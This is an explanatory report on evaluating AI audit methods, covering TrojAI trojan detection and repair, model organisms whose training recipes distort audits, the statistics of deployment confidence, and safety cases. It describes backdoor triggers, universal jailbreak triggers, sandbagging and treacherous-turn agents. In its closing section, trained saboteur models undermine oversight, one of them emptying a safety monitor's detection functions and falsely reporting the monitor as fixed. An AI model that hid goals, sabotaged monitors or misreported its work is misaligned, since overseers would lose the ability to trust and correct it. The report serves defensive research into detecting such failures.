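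Transferring detection methods between kinds of AI was harder still. Methods for images often failed on text, and teams had to do significant new work to adapt them, even when the basic idea stayed the same.

The evaluation team also looked for overfitting, in which a detector learns peculiarities of the training examples instead of general signs of a trojan. In round 4, several teams' detectors did better on the training models than on the secret ones. One team's early entries did very well on the training set and poorly on both secret sets. Its next entry did worse on the training set but better on the secret sets, and met the round's target.

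Teams did not score much better on the test set than on the holdout set, so they did not seem to have used repeated submissions to overfit to the test set. This supports using the leaderboard to estimate how well a detector would do on more models from the same round. The cross-round results show that these scores may predict little about how it would do on models from a different round.

### Trojans that nobody planted

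Ordinary training can also give a model a weakness like a trojan. If nearly all the cows in its training images stand on grass, the model may learn to use grass as a sign of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans. In another of their examples, a model that classifies sites in aerial photographs learns to associate football pitches with schools. An army that knew this could build a pitch on its base to make the model classify the base as a school.

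Natural trojans could be used to test whether detectors developed on planted faults also find faults that nobody planted. Three studies are relevant, but none settles the question.

The first study examined clean models that most detectors wrongly flagged. If these models shared a weakness, the false alarms might have been real discoveries. They tended to have had more adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist altered images, and in some rounds many had also been trained on the same dataset. Neither pattern held in every round, and the study did not establish that the flagged models had natural trojans.

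The second study searched for small patches that would fool the traffic-sign classifiers of a 2022 round. On trojaned models, the search sometimes rediscovered the planted trigger. For sign types that had a planted trigger, 73% of the patches that worked more than 80% of the time caused the same wrong answer as that trigger. Once the researchers excluded patches that overlapped with planted trojans, clean and trojaned models were about equally easy to fool. The weaknesses that nobody had planted were less reliable than the planted triggers, which the engineers had designed to work almost every time.

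The researchers concluded that natural weaknesses did not seem to distort the scores in that round. A detector could usually tell a natural weakness from a trojan by how reliably a patch worked, so it might also dismiss a natural failure that occurs only some of the time.

The third study started from the model's mistakes. Researchers trained a model to classify satellite images and checked whether its error rate for each type of site depended on irrelevant conditions, such as cloud cover or the time of day. They compared the error rate under one condition, *p*, with the rate otherwise, *p*′, using

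*z* = (*p* − *p*′) / √[*p*\*(1 − *p*\*)(1/*n* + 1/*n*′)],

where *n* and *n*′ are the numbers of images and *p*\* is the error rate for both groups together. Suppose the model misclassifies 200 of 1,000 morning images and 350 of 1,000 others. Then *z* is about −7.5, which is far too large to be chance.

For military facilities, the researchers found a *z* of −14.3 when they compared error rates on images taken between 8:00 and 9:00 with those on the rest. They had tried up to 288 time windows and reported the most extreme result, but a value that large would remain significant after correcting for the number of windows tried. The *z* value does not measure the size of the difference, because it also grows with the number of images. The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory, and they had to choose which conditions to examine. They had not yet tested whether trojan detectors flag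 models with this kind of weakness.

### Removing a trojan

IARPA extended the programme in 2022, partly to work on mitigation, meaning the removal or weakening of trojans. Discarding a large model is expensive, so its owner may prefer to repair it. TrojAI's main measure of a repair was the fidelity score:

fidelity = (*A*<sub>before</sub> − *A*<sub>after</sub>) / *A*<sub>before</sub> × *C*<sub>after</sub> / *C*<sub>before</sub>.

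*A* is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the trojan works. *C* is accuracy on ordinary inputs or, for language models, the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

Suppose a repair lowers the attack success rate from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81%. It has removed 80% of the trojan's effect and kept 90% of the model's accuracy, so its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A repair that removes the trojan but also nearly all of the model's accuracy scores close to zero.

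But repairs with the same score can still differ in an important way. A repair that eliminates the trojan but reduces the model's accuracy by 28% also scores 0.72. So does one that preserves the model's accuracy but leaves the trojan working 28% of the time, which would barely hinder an attacker who can try several times.

One repair method, selective amnesia, first trains the model on clean data with random labels, which removes both the trojan and the model's ability to do its proper task. It then restores that ability by retraining the model on a small set of correctly labelled examples without the trigger. Another method leaves the weights unchanged and uses a separate network to correct the model's activations as it runs. On image classifiers, this method scored above 0.9, compared with 0.52 for removing suspicious weights.

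Language models were much harder to repair. On a leaderboard with results from late 2024, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52 and left the trojans working 66% of the time. The entry that weakened the trojans most reduced their success rate to about 41%, but it scored 25% on MMLU, the score expected from random guessing on four-option questions.

Even 0.52 overstates how well the repair worked, because some of the test models were clean and the scoring treats a clean model as though the repair had removed its whole trojan. An entry that returned every model unchanged would therefore score 1 on each clean model and 0 on each trojaned one. The leaderboard averages imply that 12 of the 21 models had trojans, so such an entry would have scored 9/21, or 0.43.

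Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody has found a way to remove a trojan completely without damaging the model. A repair can reduce the threat, but the owner can't be certain that none of the trojan remains. If the model never had a trojan, the repair may have made it worse for no benefit.

### What the public competitions added

Academic conferences ran shorter competitions alongside TrojAI. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) describes a European Space Agency competition and compares several of the conference competitions.

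| Competition | Models | Task |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2022 | Image classifiers | Plant, detect and analyse trojans |
| ICLR 2023 | Image classifiers | Remove trojans |
| NeurIPS 2023 | One language model with 1,000 triggers | Find the triggers |
| SaTML 2024 | Language models with safety training | Find a trigger that makes the model harmful |
| European Space Agency | Forecasting models | Find the triggers |

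The NeurIPS 2022 competition was the closest to TrojAI in design, and at most 18 teams entered its detection track. Its models started from random weights, which made them a useful test for weight analysis. The digit classifiers that had to be sorted came from this competition.

In the 2023 NeurIPS competition, the organisers told entrants which outputs they had planted in a language model and asked for the matching triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) reports how often each method's triggers produced the planted outputs and how closely they matched the real triggers (recall). The winning team scored 0.987 on the first measure but only 0.167 on recall, barely above the 0.131 of a simple baseline.

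Almost any planted output therefore had other, unplanted inputs that would produce it. This is a serious problem for trigger inversion on language models, because an investigator who finds text that makes a model produce a harmful sentence can't conclude that someone planted a trojan, or that the text is its trigger.

Entrants in the SaTML competition looked for a universal trigger, a short string that makes a model answer harmful requests when added to any prompt. *Competition Report* (2024) gives results on a scale where lower scores mean more harmful answers. In one set of results, the model scored 2.5 with no trigger, −7.1 with the planted trigger, and −7.0 with the best entry's trigger, which had only a fragment in common with the planted one.

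A developer who wants to know whether a model can become dangerous can learn most of what matters from a near match to the planted trigger, but someone who wants to block the trigger or find out who planted it needs the original. In an auditing game like AuditBench, reproducing some of the planted behaviour's effects might earn no credit.

### From planted triggers to learned goals

Alignment researchers could copy much of TrojAI's design. They could keep some organisms secret, hold back a second set to catch overfitting, include as many ordinary models as misaligned ones, and run each detector on organisms from earlier rounds. They would probably also face false alarms, as TrojAI did, because ordinary models have odd habits and accidental weaknesses that a detector can mistake for misalignment. The auditors in the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game also had trouble with false alarms.

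The detectors are less likely to carry over. Weight analysis learns from labelled examples of the failure, and nobody has natural examples of a model that successfully hides a long-term goal. Researchers could train a detector on organisms instead, but TrojAI's detectors often failed on the next round, even though the same evaluation team had planted the same general kind of fault in similar models. The difference between organisms and a model with a natural hidden goal is probably larger than the difference between those rounds.

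Trigger inversion requires a clear specification of the bad output. A traffic-sign classifier has a limited number of wrong answers, so a program can try them all. There is no such list for a model whose goal is to escape oversight, because it could pursue that goal through many different actions. Its trigger might also be a belief, such as the belief that nobody is watching. Many different inputs could produce that belief, and no particular patch or phrase would reveal it.

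An outside attacker needs a trojan to work every time it is triggered and to have no effect otherwise, and many detectors look for this sharp contrast. A tendency that a model picks up in ordinary training might instead appear weakly in many situations. That could make it easier to notice in everyday use, as with GPT-4o's flattery, but harder for a trojan detector to find. A model that deliberately concealed its goal would be harder to catch either way.

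TrojAI's evaluation team tried to produce a failure of this last kind without planting it. They built simple environments in which an agent had an incentive to behave well while an observer was present and misbehave afterwards, a small version of the treacherous turn. No agent learned to do this through ordinary reinforcement learning, but the team could easily train the behaviour in directly by poisoning the data or having the agent imitate examples.

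Those agents were far simpler than a modern language model, so the result is weak evidence about whether treacherous turns will arise in one. But the result left the programme with no natural case for testing its detectors, and the planted version came from the same methods as its other trojans.

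## How the training recipe distorts what a test shows

An auditing method can find a planted behaviour by detecting side effects of how researchers planted it, and a natural failure might not have those side effects. TrojAI's over-specialised detectors were an early warning of this problem, and researchers have since identified some of these side effects in language models.

Most model organisms come from narrow fine-tuning, in which researchers train a finished model on data about a single subject or behaviour. In *narrow finetuning is different* (2025), Alex Cloud and Stewy Slocum compare this with the broader training that AI companies use. Narrow data cover so little of a model's behaviour that strange habits can develop elsewhere, where broader training would have corrected them. Narrow data can also make the planted subject far too prominent. When Slocum planted false facts in models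 to test auditors, the models brought up the facts in conversations that had little to do with them, which made the test too easy.

Cloud and Slocum also suspect that behaviour learned this way is fragile. A researcher who had worked on password-locked models, which perform badly unless the prompt contains a password, replied that this was supported by a small experiment, in which the locked behaviour was more fragile when it came from fine-tuning than when the model had it from the start of training. The researcher guessed that the original study had underestimated by a factor of two to ten how many examples are needed to restore a model's performance.

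### A trace in unrelated text

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed that an investigator can often work out the subject of an organism's training from text that has nothing to do with it. Their method compares the organism with the original model:

1. Run 10,000 passages of ordinary text through both models, and record the activations in a middle layer for each of the first five tokens.
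2. Subtract the original model's activations from the organism's and average over all the passages. For each token position, this gives

*d* = average of (*h*<sub>organism</sub> − *h*<sub>original</sub>).

3. Decode *d* into words, for instance by inserting it into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a word, and seeing which words the model then considers most likely.
4. Amplify *d* by adding a multiple of it to the organism's activations while the organism answers everyday requests.

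One organism had developed a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers. Decoding its *d* produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers amplified *d* and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the answer included a "cozy cat coffee". For an organism trained on risky financial advice, the decoded words included "stocks" and "investments".

The team tested 33 organisms with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. It gave the decoded words and amplified answers to an AI investigator, which could also question both models. Another AI scored, on a scale from 1 to 5, the investigator's description of the training.

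| Investigator's evidence | Scored at least 2 | Scored at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers and 50 questions | 39% | 1% |
| The trace, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| The trace and five questions | 91% | 30% |

An investigator could often score a 2 by identifying only the general subject, for example by reporting that a model had trained on medical text, without discovering that its advice was harmful. Six of the organisms had learned from harmful advice. With the trace alone, the investigator reliably noticed bad training data or odd behaviour in three of those six.

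Training on one professional field left a weaker trace than narrow training did, and the broad training that turns a pre-trained model into a chatbot left little or none. The team also compared some organisms with versions of the model from before its chat training, so that *d* reflected both the chat training and the planted facts. The investigator still did about as well, because a small amount of narrow training at the end had masked the effects of the chat training.

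Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict the documents better by representing cakes all the time, whatever it happens to be reading. To test this, they replaced the organism's activations with the original model's, but only in the direction of *d*. If *u* is the vector of length 1 in that direction, the network continues with

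*h*′ = *h*<sub>organism</sub> + [*u* · (*h*<sub>original</sub> − *h*<sub>organism</sub>)]*u*.

The change made all three tested models worse at predicting the organisms' training documents, as the explanation implies. It also made two of them better at predicting ordinary text. The third model's activations had shifted so much overall that its result on ordinary text was hard to interpret.

As expected, adding unrelated text to the training data weakened the trace. Adding 4,000 ordinary web pages to 40,000 documents about the planted facts reduced it considerably, and with 40,000 web pages, no investigator averaged more than 2 out of 5. But in a small Llama model, the first 4,000 pages also weakened the planted belief that the organism was meant to have.

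### The same behaviour from seven recipes

Those 33 organisms differed in what they had learned and how strongly, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the recipe. Szablewski and colleagues designed their organisms to measure that effect, using three harmless behaviours: believing eight false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions.

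They planted each behaviour in a one-billion-parameter OLMo model using seven recipes. Six start from the finished model and use example conversations, synthetic documents or preference optimisation, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, which they call integrated training, repeats the preference optimisation that OLMo's developers originally ran, with some of the examples changed to fit the behaviour. This is possible because OLMo's training data are public. They had 61 organisms in total, including versions based on a small Gemma model and some extra variants.

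The team adjusted the training so that organisms with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. The integrated OLMo organisms showed the cake behaviour on 31% of relevant prompts, the Italian food behaviour on 12% and the submarine behaviour on 81%. Almost all the other organisms were within six percentage points of the integrated version.

Another 96 models were made by distillation, which here means training a clean model on answers written by a model that already has the behaviour. The clean model, or student, always came from the other model family.

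The researchers then tried four ways of reading the behaviour from activations, including the amplification method described above. Another, the logit lens, converts a model's activations directly into likely words. The Jacobian lens does the same after correcting for how later layers would have changed the activations. The fourth, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

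| Organisms | Average success rate of activation oracles |
|---|---|
| All 61-model suite recipes together | 41.1% |
| Integrated training | 10.8% |
| Students of organisms trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of organisms trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of organisms trained by preference optimisation | 5.6% |

A developer who relied on the overall average would overestimate the oracles' success rate on integrated organisms by a factor of nearly four. The integrated version was also among the hardest to read with amplification, although the logit lens worked fairly well on the integrated Italian food organism.

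Student models may be hard to interpret because they learn from a teacher's ordinary answers, in which the planted behaviour appears only now and then, and never see the artificial documents or conversations used to plant it. Natural failures can spread in much the same way, as the habit of mentioning goblins did, but a student isn't more realistic just because it is harder to interpret.

The integrated and distilled organisms were hard to read, but few other patterns held. The order of the recipes from easiest to hardest changed with the behaviour, the reading method and sometimes the base model. Submarine organisms were also harder to read when trained on wholly AI-written examples than on adapted ones. Shuffling the training data made little difference, so chance in training probably does not explain the variation between recipes, though the team checked this only for the cake behaviour.

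Mixing in unrelated data had a less consistent effect than Minder and colleagues found. In eight comparisons between OLMo organisms trained with and without unrelated data, the oracles did substantially worse on the mixed version in two, substantially better in two and about the same in four. One possible reason is that Szablewski and colleagues held the strength of the behaviour constant, whereas mixing had weakened the planted beliefs in the earlier experiment. This explains at most part of the difference, because in that experiment the trace also faded in two models whose beliefs weakened much less.

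### Damage can hide a behaviour

Training can also damage an organism in ways unrelated to its target behaviour. Wang and colleagues propose checking for this alongside the target-behaviour rate and its control. An organism should keep the original model's general knowledge and its ability to hold a conversation, and its reasoning and activations should look like the original's on unrelated prompts.

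To test the reasoning, they show a judge model some maths solutions from both models and ask which model wrote a new one. If the judge is right a fraction *a* of the time, the organism scores 2(1 − *a*), capped at 1. The score is 1 if the judge can only guess and 0.2 if it is right 90% of the time. To test the activations, they decode the trace as Minder and colleagues did, and the score is 1 minus the share of words related to the planted subject.

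Wang and colleagues applied these criteria to 80 published organisms based on a two-billion-parameter Gemma model. Each organism follows a hidden rule for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car. The organisms' original training covered only the one-word answers. On average, they scored 86% of the original model's level for conversation and 47% for the naturalness of their reasoning. The team then retrained all 80 on the same rules with preference optimisation, which restored much of what the organisms had lost.

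The logit lens became better at revealing the rule in the organisms whose knowledge and conversational ability had recovered most. Adding the criteria to a statistical model of these improvements explained an extra 25% of the variation. The team found a similar pattern in 19 of the Lottery organisms, where the logit lens's success correlated with general knowledge at 0.76 and with conversational ability at 0.61.

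This can be consistent with the work on traces, in which the more natural organisms were harder to read, because the two results concern different side effects. A trace keeps the planted subject active whatever text the model reads, so even a weak tool can find it. Damage can instead make a model harder to read. The logit lens depends on activations that correspond to sensible words, and a model that can no longer do anything except answer "yes" or "no" may have fewer of them.

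Which effect is larger seems to depend on the organism. Among Wang and colleagues' medical organisms, those with a racial bias were easier to read with the Jacobian lens if they had kept more of their medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). Those with a gender bias were harder to read if they had kept more of their conversational ability (−0.40). These organisms had almost no trace in unrelated text, so something else must explain the gender result. All of these results are correlations, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that damage caused the differences.

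Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated data as possible without losing the behaviour, while Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data without a specific reason. Training had left almost no trace in Wang and colleagues' medical organisms for extra data to remove, and chat data made the organisms' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. With one chat dataset, 11.1% of the organisms' maths solutions contained bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model. A team could therefore measure the trace first, add data only if it finds one, and then check that the added data have not left a new trace.

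Some organisms may have both problems. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note from June 2026, examines several published sets of organisms, including AuditBench. One AuditBench organism built on a Qwen model used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100%. Organisms trained on documents also recited their training data. Of 18,584 responses, 15.2% mentioned the fictional AI system or laboratory from those documents. In a sample of 300 such responses, 41% were unrelated to the prompt, and about half of those described the hidden behaviour as fact.

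Together these figures imply that an auditor who collected 100 responses like these could expect about three to give the answer away for no reason. This might partly explain why text completion worked much better on AuditBench's document-trained organisms than on the others, although AuditBench's main experiments used a larger Llama model.

One of AuditBench's developers replied that the team had deliberately trained the Qwen organisms without reasoning, which probably caused the broken format. Another commenter thought most of the evidence of damage was weak, since a model trained to be poetic or funny will naturally follow precise instructions less well. This commenter agreed that the planted behaviours were too conspicuous for a demanding test of auditors.

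How much this matters depends on the organism's purpose. A commenter on *Three types of model organism* notes that worst-case organisms don't have to be realistic, only harder than the real problem. Some damage might therefore be acceptable, but a conspicuous trace would not be, because it could make the organism too easy.

Narrow training is partly realistic. Cloud and Slocum point out that the later stages of commercial training are probably much narrower than pre-training, and that some AI companies' customers fine-tune models on their own narrow data. A model with a real hidden goal might also represent that goal in unrelated situations, but researchers have no confirmed example of such a model to check.

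Most of this evidence comes from small models. The Lottery organisms have about one billion parameters, and Szablewski and colleagues think models of that size are probably incapable of more sophisticated behaviour such as deception. The medical organisms have eight billion. Traces also appeared in models with up to 32 billion, but the percentages above can't be assumed to hold for the much larger models that companies deploy.

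### Moving an organism back towards the original

Wang and colleagues also tried to repair organisms after training by merging their weights with those of the original model:

*W* = (1 − *q*)*W*<sub>base</sub> + *qW*<sub>target</sub>.

Here *W*<sub>target</sub> is the organism's weights and *W*<sub>base</sub> is the original model's. If a weight was 0.50 before training and 0.60 afterwards, setting *q* to 0.8 gives 0.58. A *q* of 1 leaves the organism unchanged, and a *q* of 0 restores the original model.

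They tried this on one of their age-bias organisms. At *q* = 1, it chose aggressive treatment for 72% of young patients, but its medical accuracy was only 82% of the original model's. As *q* fell, accuracy rose to 97% of the original's, and the judge could no longer distinguish the organism's reasoning from the original's. The bias was about as strong at *q* = 0.8 as at *q* = 1, with the control rate unchanged, but at 0.6 and below it fell below the team's minimum of 60%.

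Merging shrinks every change from fine-tuning by the same proportion, so it works only when the behaviour survives the shrinking better than the damage does. The average benefit was modest. Among organisms that met the thresholds for the age bias, the combined score for knowledge, conversation, medical accuracy and naturalness was 0.970 with merging and 0.958 without. The gains for the other two biases were smaller.

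### When a benchmark becomes the target

Side effects of training do more harm when developers use the same organisms repeatedly to choose between tools. Suppose a team tries many versions of an auditing tool, and each version's score is the sum of two independent parts. One part, *a*, is its skill at finding the behaviour itself, and the other, *t*, is its skill at exploiting the recipe's side effects. If both vary between versions according to a normal distribution, a version that scores *x* points above average will on average be ahead in *a* by only

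*x* × *σ*<sub>a</sub>² / (*σ*<sub>a</sub>² + *σ*<sub>t</sub>²),

where *σ*<sub>a</sub> and *σ*<sub>t</sub> are the standard deviations. If these are 2 and 6 points, a version that is 10 points above average owes just one of those points to *a*.

The other nine points reflect a real improvement on those organisms, so repeating the test would confirm it, as would testing the tool on new organisms made in the same way. If the team builds on the winning version and selects again, the tool's score could rise for years with little improvement on natural failures.

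AuditBench may provide a small example. White-box tools tuned on organisms trained more mildly against confessing made the investigator worse on some of the organisms trained more harshly. However, the experiment was not designed to measure selection, and different organisms may simply need different tools. Wang et al. and Arcadia Alignment both warn that their own measures of realism could also become targets that people optimize organisms for. An organism could then score well on all of them and still be unnatural in a way nobody measures.

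The most direct remedy is to develop a tool on some recipes and test it on others. A team could develop it on organisms trained on conversations and documents, and keep integrated and distilled organisms for the final test. The Lottery results suggest that this would expose many tools whose scores depend on the recipe. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing across many recipes and not treating the result on any single organism as meaningful. TrojAI similarly tested trojan detectors across rounds.

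TrojAI's secret models exposed detectors that had overfitted to the published ones, but they couldn't show whether a detector depended on the training recipe, because engineers had made both sets in the same way. A secret set would be more useful if its builders also kept the recipe secret. However, outsiders can't check secret organisms for mistakes, as they can with the Lottery models, which are public along with their training data.

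Controls can show what a tool is responding to. Szablewski and colleagues matched organisms for the strength of their behaviour, so they could attribute the remaining differences to the recipe with more confidence. They also asked an AI without any special tools to identify the behaviours from ordinary answers. It did fairly well on OLMo submarine organisms trained on documents, so the team left document-trained submarine organisms out of its main results. Another useful control would be a model trained on the same subject without the failure. If a tool flags models trained on good medical advice as often as those trained on bad advice, it is detecting medical content. Kane and colleagues caught a similar mistake by using matched controls.

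Test suites also need replacing once tools have adapted to them, as happened in TrojAI after two teams got perfect scores. Alignment suites are too new to have a comparable record, but distillation could make replacements easier to produce. Students distilled from organisms made by ordinary preference optimisation were at least as hard for the oracles to read as integrated organisms, and making them did not require repeating a stage of the original model's training. A team that introduces a new suite should also run its old tools on it. Otherwise, the team won't know whether a lower score means a harder test or a worse tool.

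## How much confidence in deployment such tests can justify

A developer might decide to release a new model because its auditing method caught every organism in a test and then found nothing wrong with the new model. This reasoning relies on four further assumptions:

- The method would catch nearly all organisms of this kind, not just the ones in the test.
- A natural failure would be about as easy to catch as the planted ones.
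- The new model behaved in the audit as it will behave in use.
- The remaining risk is small enough for the planned use.

Testing more organisms of the same kind helps check only the assumption about organisms. The worked examples below use invented numbers to show how much confidence in deployment depends on the other assumptions.

### A perfect score on 60 organisms

Suppose the method flags all 60 organisms in the test. It may still have been lucky. If it misses a share *m* of all organisms of this kind, and the 60 results are independent, the chance of a perfect score is

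(1 − *m*)<sup>60</sup>.

If a detection technique has a true miss rate of 10%, the chance that it catches all 60 misaligned organisms in a test is about 0.2%. With a miss rate of 5%, the chance is about 4.6%. By convention, the developer can rule out with 95% confidence any miss rate that would produce a perfect score less than 5% of the time, so a perfect score on 60 organisms rules out miss rates above about 5%. For *n* organisms, the upper limit on the miss rate is roughly 3/*n*, so a perfect score on 300 organisms would lower it to 1%.

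The limit applies to natural failures only if they resemble the organisms in the sample.

### When 60 organisms count as 18

The 60 results may not be independent, for example if the organisms cover only 15 behaviours, each planted in four versions. AuditBench is similar, with 14 behaviours in four versions each. A method that catches one version of a behaviour will often catch the other three, so those three add less information than three new behaviours would.

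If there are *k* versions of each behaviour, and the results on any two versions have a correlation of *ρ*, the effective number of organisms is

*n* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*].

With a correlation of 0.8, this is 60/3.4, or about 18. The limit on the miss rate rises from 5% to roughly 17%.

A developer can't estimate how correlated results are across organisms from a perfect score, because there are no misses to compare. It would have to check whether other methods' misses on the same organisms were concentrated in a few behaviours.

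A shared training recipe can also reduce the effective number of organisms. If the 60 organisms came from four recipes, with 15 organisms each, a correlation of only 0.2 within each recipe would reduce the effective number to about 16. In large groups, even a weak correlation removes most of the organisms' value as separate tests.

### From a clean audit to a probability

The developer mainly wants to know how likely it is that the new model is misaligned, given that it passed the test. That depends on the method's sensitivity, its false-alarm rate and how likely misalignment was before the test.

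If 100 of 1,000 models are misaligned and an audit wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones, 810 of the 900 sound models pass. If the audit catches 90% of misaligned models (a sensitivity of 0.9), 10 of them also pass, so the chance that a model with a clean audit is misaligned is 10/820, or about 1.2%. If it catches 30%, 70 misaligned models pass and the chance is 70/880, or about 8%.

In general, a clean audit multiplies the odds of misalignment by

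(1 − *s*) / (1 − *f*),

where *s* is the sensitivity and *f* the false-alarm rate. The odds fall to one ninth of their earlier value in the first case, but only to seven ninths in the second. An audit with a sensitivity of 0.3 leaves the developer with nearly the same doubt as before.

The 10% starting probability is also a guess. A developer who started at 50% would end at 10% after the more sensitive audit and 44% after the less sensitive one.

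A technique may well be much less sensitive to natural failures than to model organisms, since changing the training recipe alone made AuditBench's best tool much less successful.

### More organisms or more realistic ones

A developer can use the same arithmetic to compare the value of a larger sample with that of better transfer. Suppose the developer isn't sure whether a natural failure would resemble its organisms. If it would, assume the method misses cases at the highest rate a perfect score allows, which is 5% for 60 independent organisms and 0.5% for 600. If it would not, assume the method flags misaligned models 10% of the time, the same rate as for sound ones.

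The table gives the chance that a model is misaligned after a clean audit, again starting from 10%.

| Chance that a natural failure resembles the organisms | After 60 organisms | After 600 organisms |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| 90% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 9.1% |

If transfer is certain, testing ten times as many organisms cuts the risk to about a tenth. If the chance of transfer is 50%, the extra 540 organisms lower the risk by only about a quarter of a percentage point, whereas raising that chance to 90% lowers it by almost four points. Even at 90%, no number of organisms could bring the risk below 1.1%.

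A developer with money for another 540 organisms would therefore usually do better to spend it on new recipes or on checking the method against known natural failures. The exception is a developer with good reason to expect the results to transfer, perhaps because it wants to detect a visible failure such as flattery and has tested the method on real cases.

### Why failure can be more informative than success

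A method that can't catch an easy model organism probably won't catch a harder failure that arises naturally. Success on the organism doesn't show that the method would catch such a failure, because it may have worked only because the organism was easy.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a new method works on natural failures. A method that does would catch an easy model organism 95% of the time, but one that doesn't would still catch it 60% of the time. The developer's confidence therefore rises from 50% to 61% if the method catches the organism, and falls to 11% if it misses.

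The argument for worst-case organisms is that when an organism is hard enough to catch, a method's success is more informative than its failure. Suppose a developer is 50% confident that a method works, and that a working method would catch the organism half the time and a non-working one only 10% of the time. Success then raises the developer's confidence to 83%, while failure lowers it to 36%.

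A method could also fail on an organism that looks easy because training damaged the organism, or because the method was built to detect strategic deception and the organism is only acting on reflex. A team should rule out both explanations before it abandons the method.

### The place of organisms in a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case breaks that claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each, so a reviewer can see which evidence the conclusion depends on.

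Two groups proposed early versions of safety cases for advanced AI in 2024. Clymer and colleagues suggested that a developer could argue that its system cannot cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, or that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm. They added an argument for much more powerful systems, based on deferring to credible AI advisers. Balesni and colleagues applied similar reasoning to scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They cautioned that developers could not yet confidently meet many of the assumptions behind such arguments.

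Organisms can contribute to each of the main arguments in a different way:

- **Inability.** The developer has to show that the model is not hiding its abilities in tests. Organisms trained to underperform reveal whether the developer's methods would recover hidden abilities.
- **Safeguards.** The developer assumes that the model may be misaligned and asks whether monitoring and restrictions would stop it. An organism trained to cause harm can play the part of the misaligned model.
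- **Trustworthiness.** The developer argues that the model has no harmful goals. Organisms give an estimate of how often an audit would find such goals if they were there.

The claim that test results transfer from model organisms to naturally misaligned models is probably easiest to defend for safeguards. A monitor can look for deleted files whatever the model's motive, so it matters less whether the organism's motive is realistic. But the organism still has to attempt the kinds of harm that a naturally misaligned model would choose, and a clever one might avoid anything as obvious as deleting files.

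The trustworthiness argument is the hardest to make. Anthropic's 2024 safety-case sketches consider a model that might be able to cause a catastrophe, hold back in capability tests and undermine monitoring. Its developers may have circumstantial evidence that it isn't strategically deceptive, but they can't make a simple case for that conclusion.

By late 2026, developers had started to apply safety cases to training as well as release. In September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which the company's publications list, *Safety Systems*, describes as initial guidelines covering technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and not to the use of the finished model, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI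 calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

The guidelines recommend live monitoring with high recall (sensitivity) and a system that can pause a training run before it leads to harm. Measuring recall requires known cases. Some can come from real incidents, and model organisms could supply actions that no model has yet been caught taking.

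### A risk report and its outside review

Anthropic used model organisms as one source of evidence in a 2025 report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work and so contribute to a later catastrophe. The company claimed that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing complex tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that were consistent across conversations. The organism tests helped support the last claim because they suggested that Anthropic's audits would have found such goals.

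METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was very low but suggested that Anthropic might have overstated the strength of the organism tests. METR found it unsurprising that auditors had caught behaviours so "broad, common, easily-triggered and surprising", especially when the auditors could see the training data. It considered the results weak evidence of whether Anthropic would catch rarer or more sophisticated misalignment.

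The two studies METR had in mind were also less informative than tests on two unrelated organisms would have been, because both used an organism trained on documents about made-up biases in reward models.

METR classed its objection as minor, meaning that it was very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. METR's own confidence came partly from Opus 4's limited abilities and from experience with earlier models, so the organism tests did not need to be especially strong. For a model that can complete long, complex tasks on its own, a developer could not rely on limited abilities in the same way and would have to rely more on evidence about the model's goals.

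The review also led Anthropic to correct one of the facts behind the case. METR asked whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, since a model penalised for suspicious reasoning may learn to leave it out. Anthropic first replied that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report. A test on model organisms would not have uncovered this mistake, because it concerned how Anthropic had trained Opus 4.

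### What the saboteur test added

Anthropic's risk report had cited its pre-deployment audits as evidence that Claude models were unlikely to sabotage the company. Treutlein and colleagues ran a blind test of whether such an audit would detect a model that was plainly sabotaging the company. A researcher correctly identified three of the five models as saboteurs and the other two as sound.

The researcher put the chance that the saboteurs were trying to harm Anthropic at more than 97%, and said he would try hard to block their broad deployment. For each sound model, he put that chance below 50%. Asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur had made the monitor's detection functions return empty results and then reported that it was fixed.

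A sample of three saboteurs is too small to give a useful estimate of sensitivity, because an auditor who catches only 37% of such saboteurs would still have a 5% chance of catching all three. An auditor who wrongly accuses 78% of sound models would have about the same chance of clearing both sound models in the sample.

The saboteurs were also easier to catch than Anthropic had planned. The team trained them to sabotage work done for Anthropic, but some of the sabotage spread to unrelated coding tasks, where the agent had more chances to see it. The agent also obtained confessions by writing the start of a model's reply and by reading its private reasoning. These methods might not work on a saboteur that developed naturally, though the researcher also found openly destructive actions by all three models.

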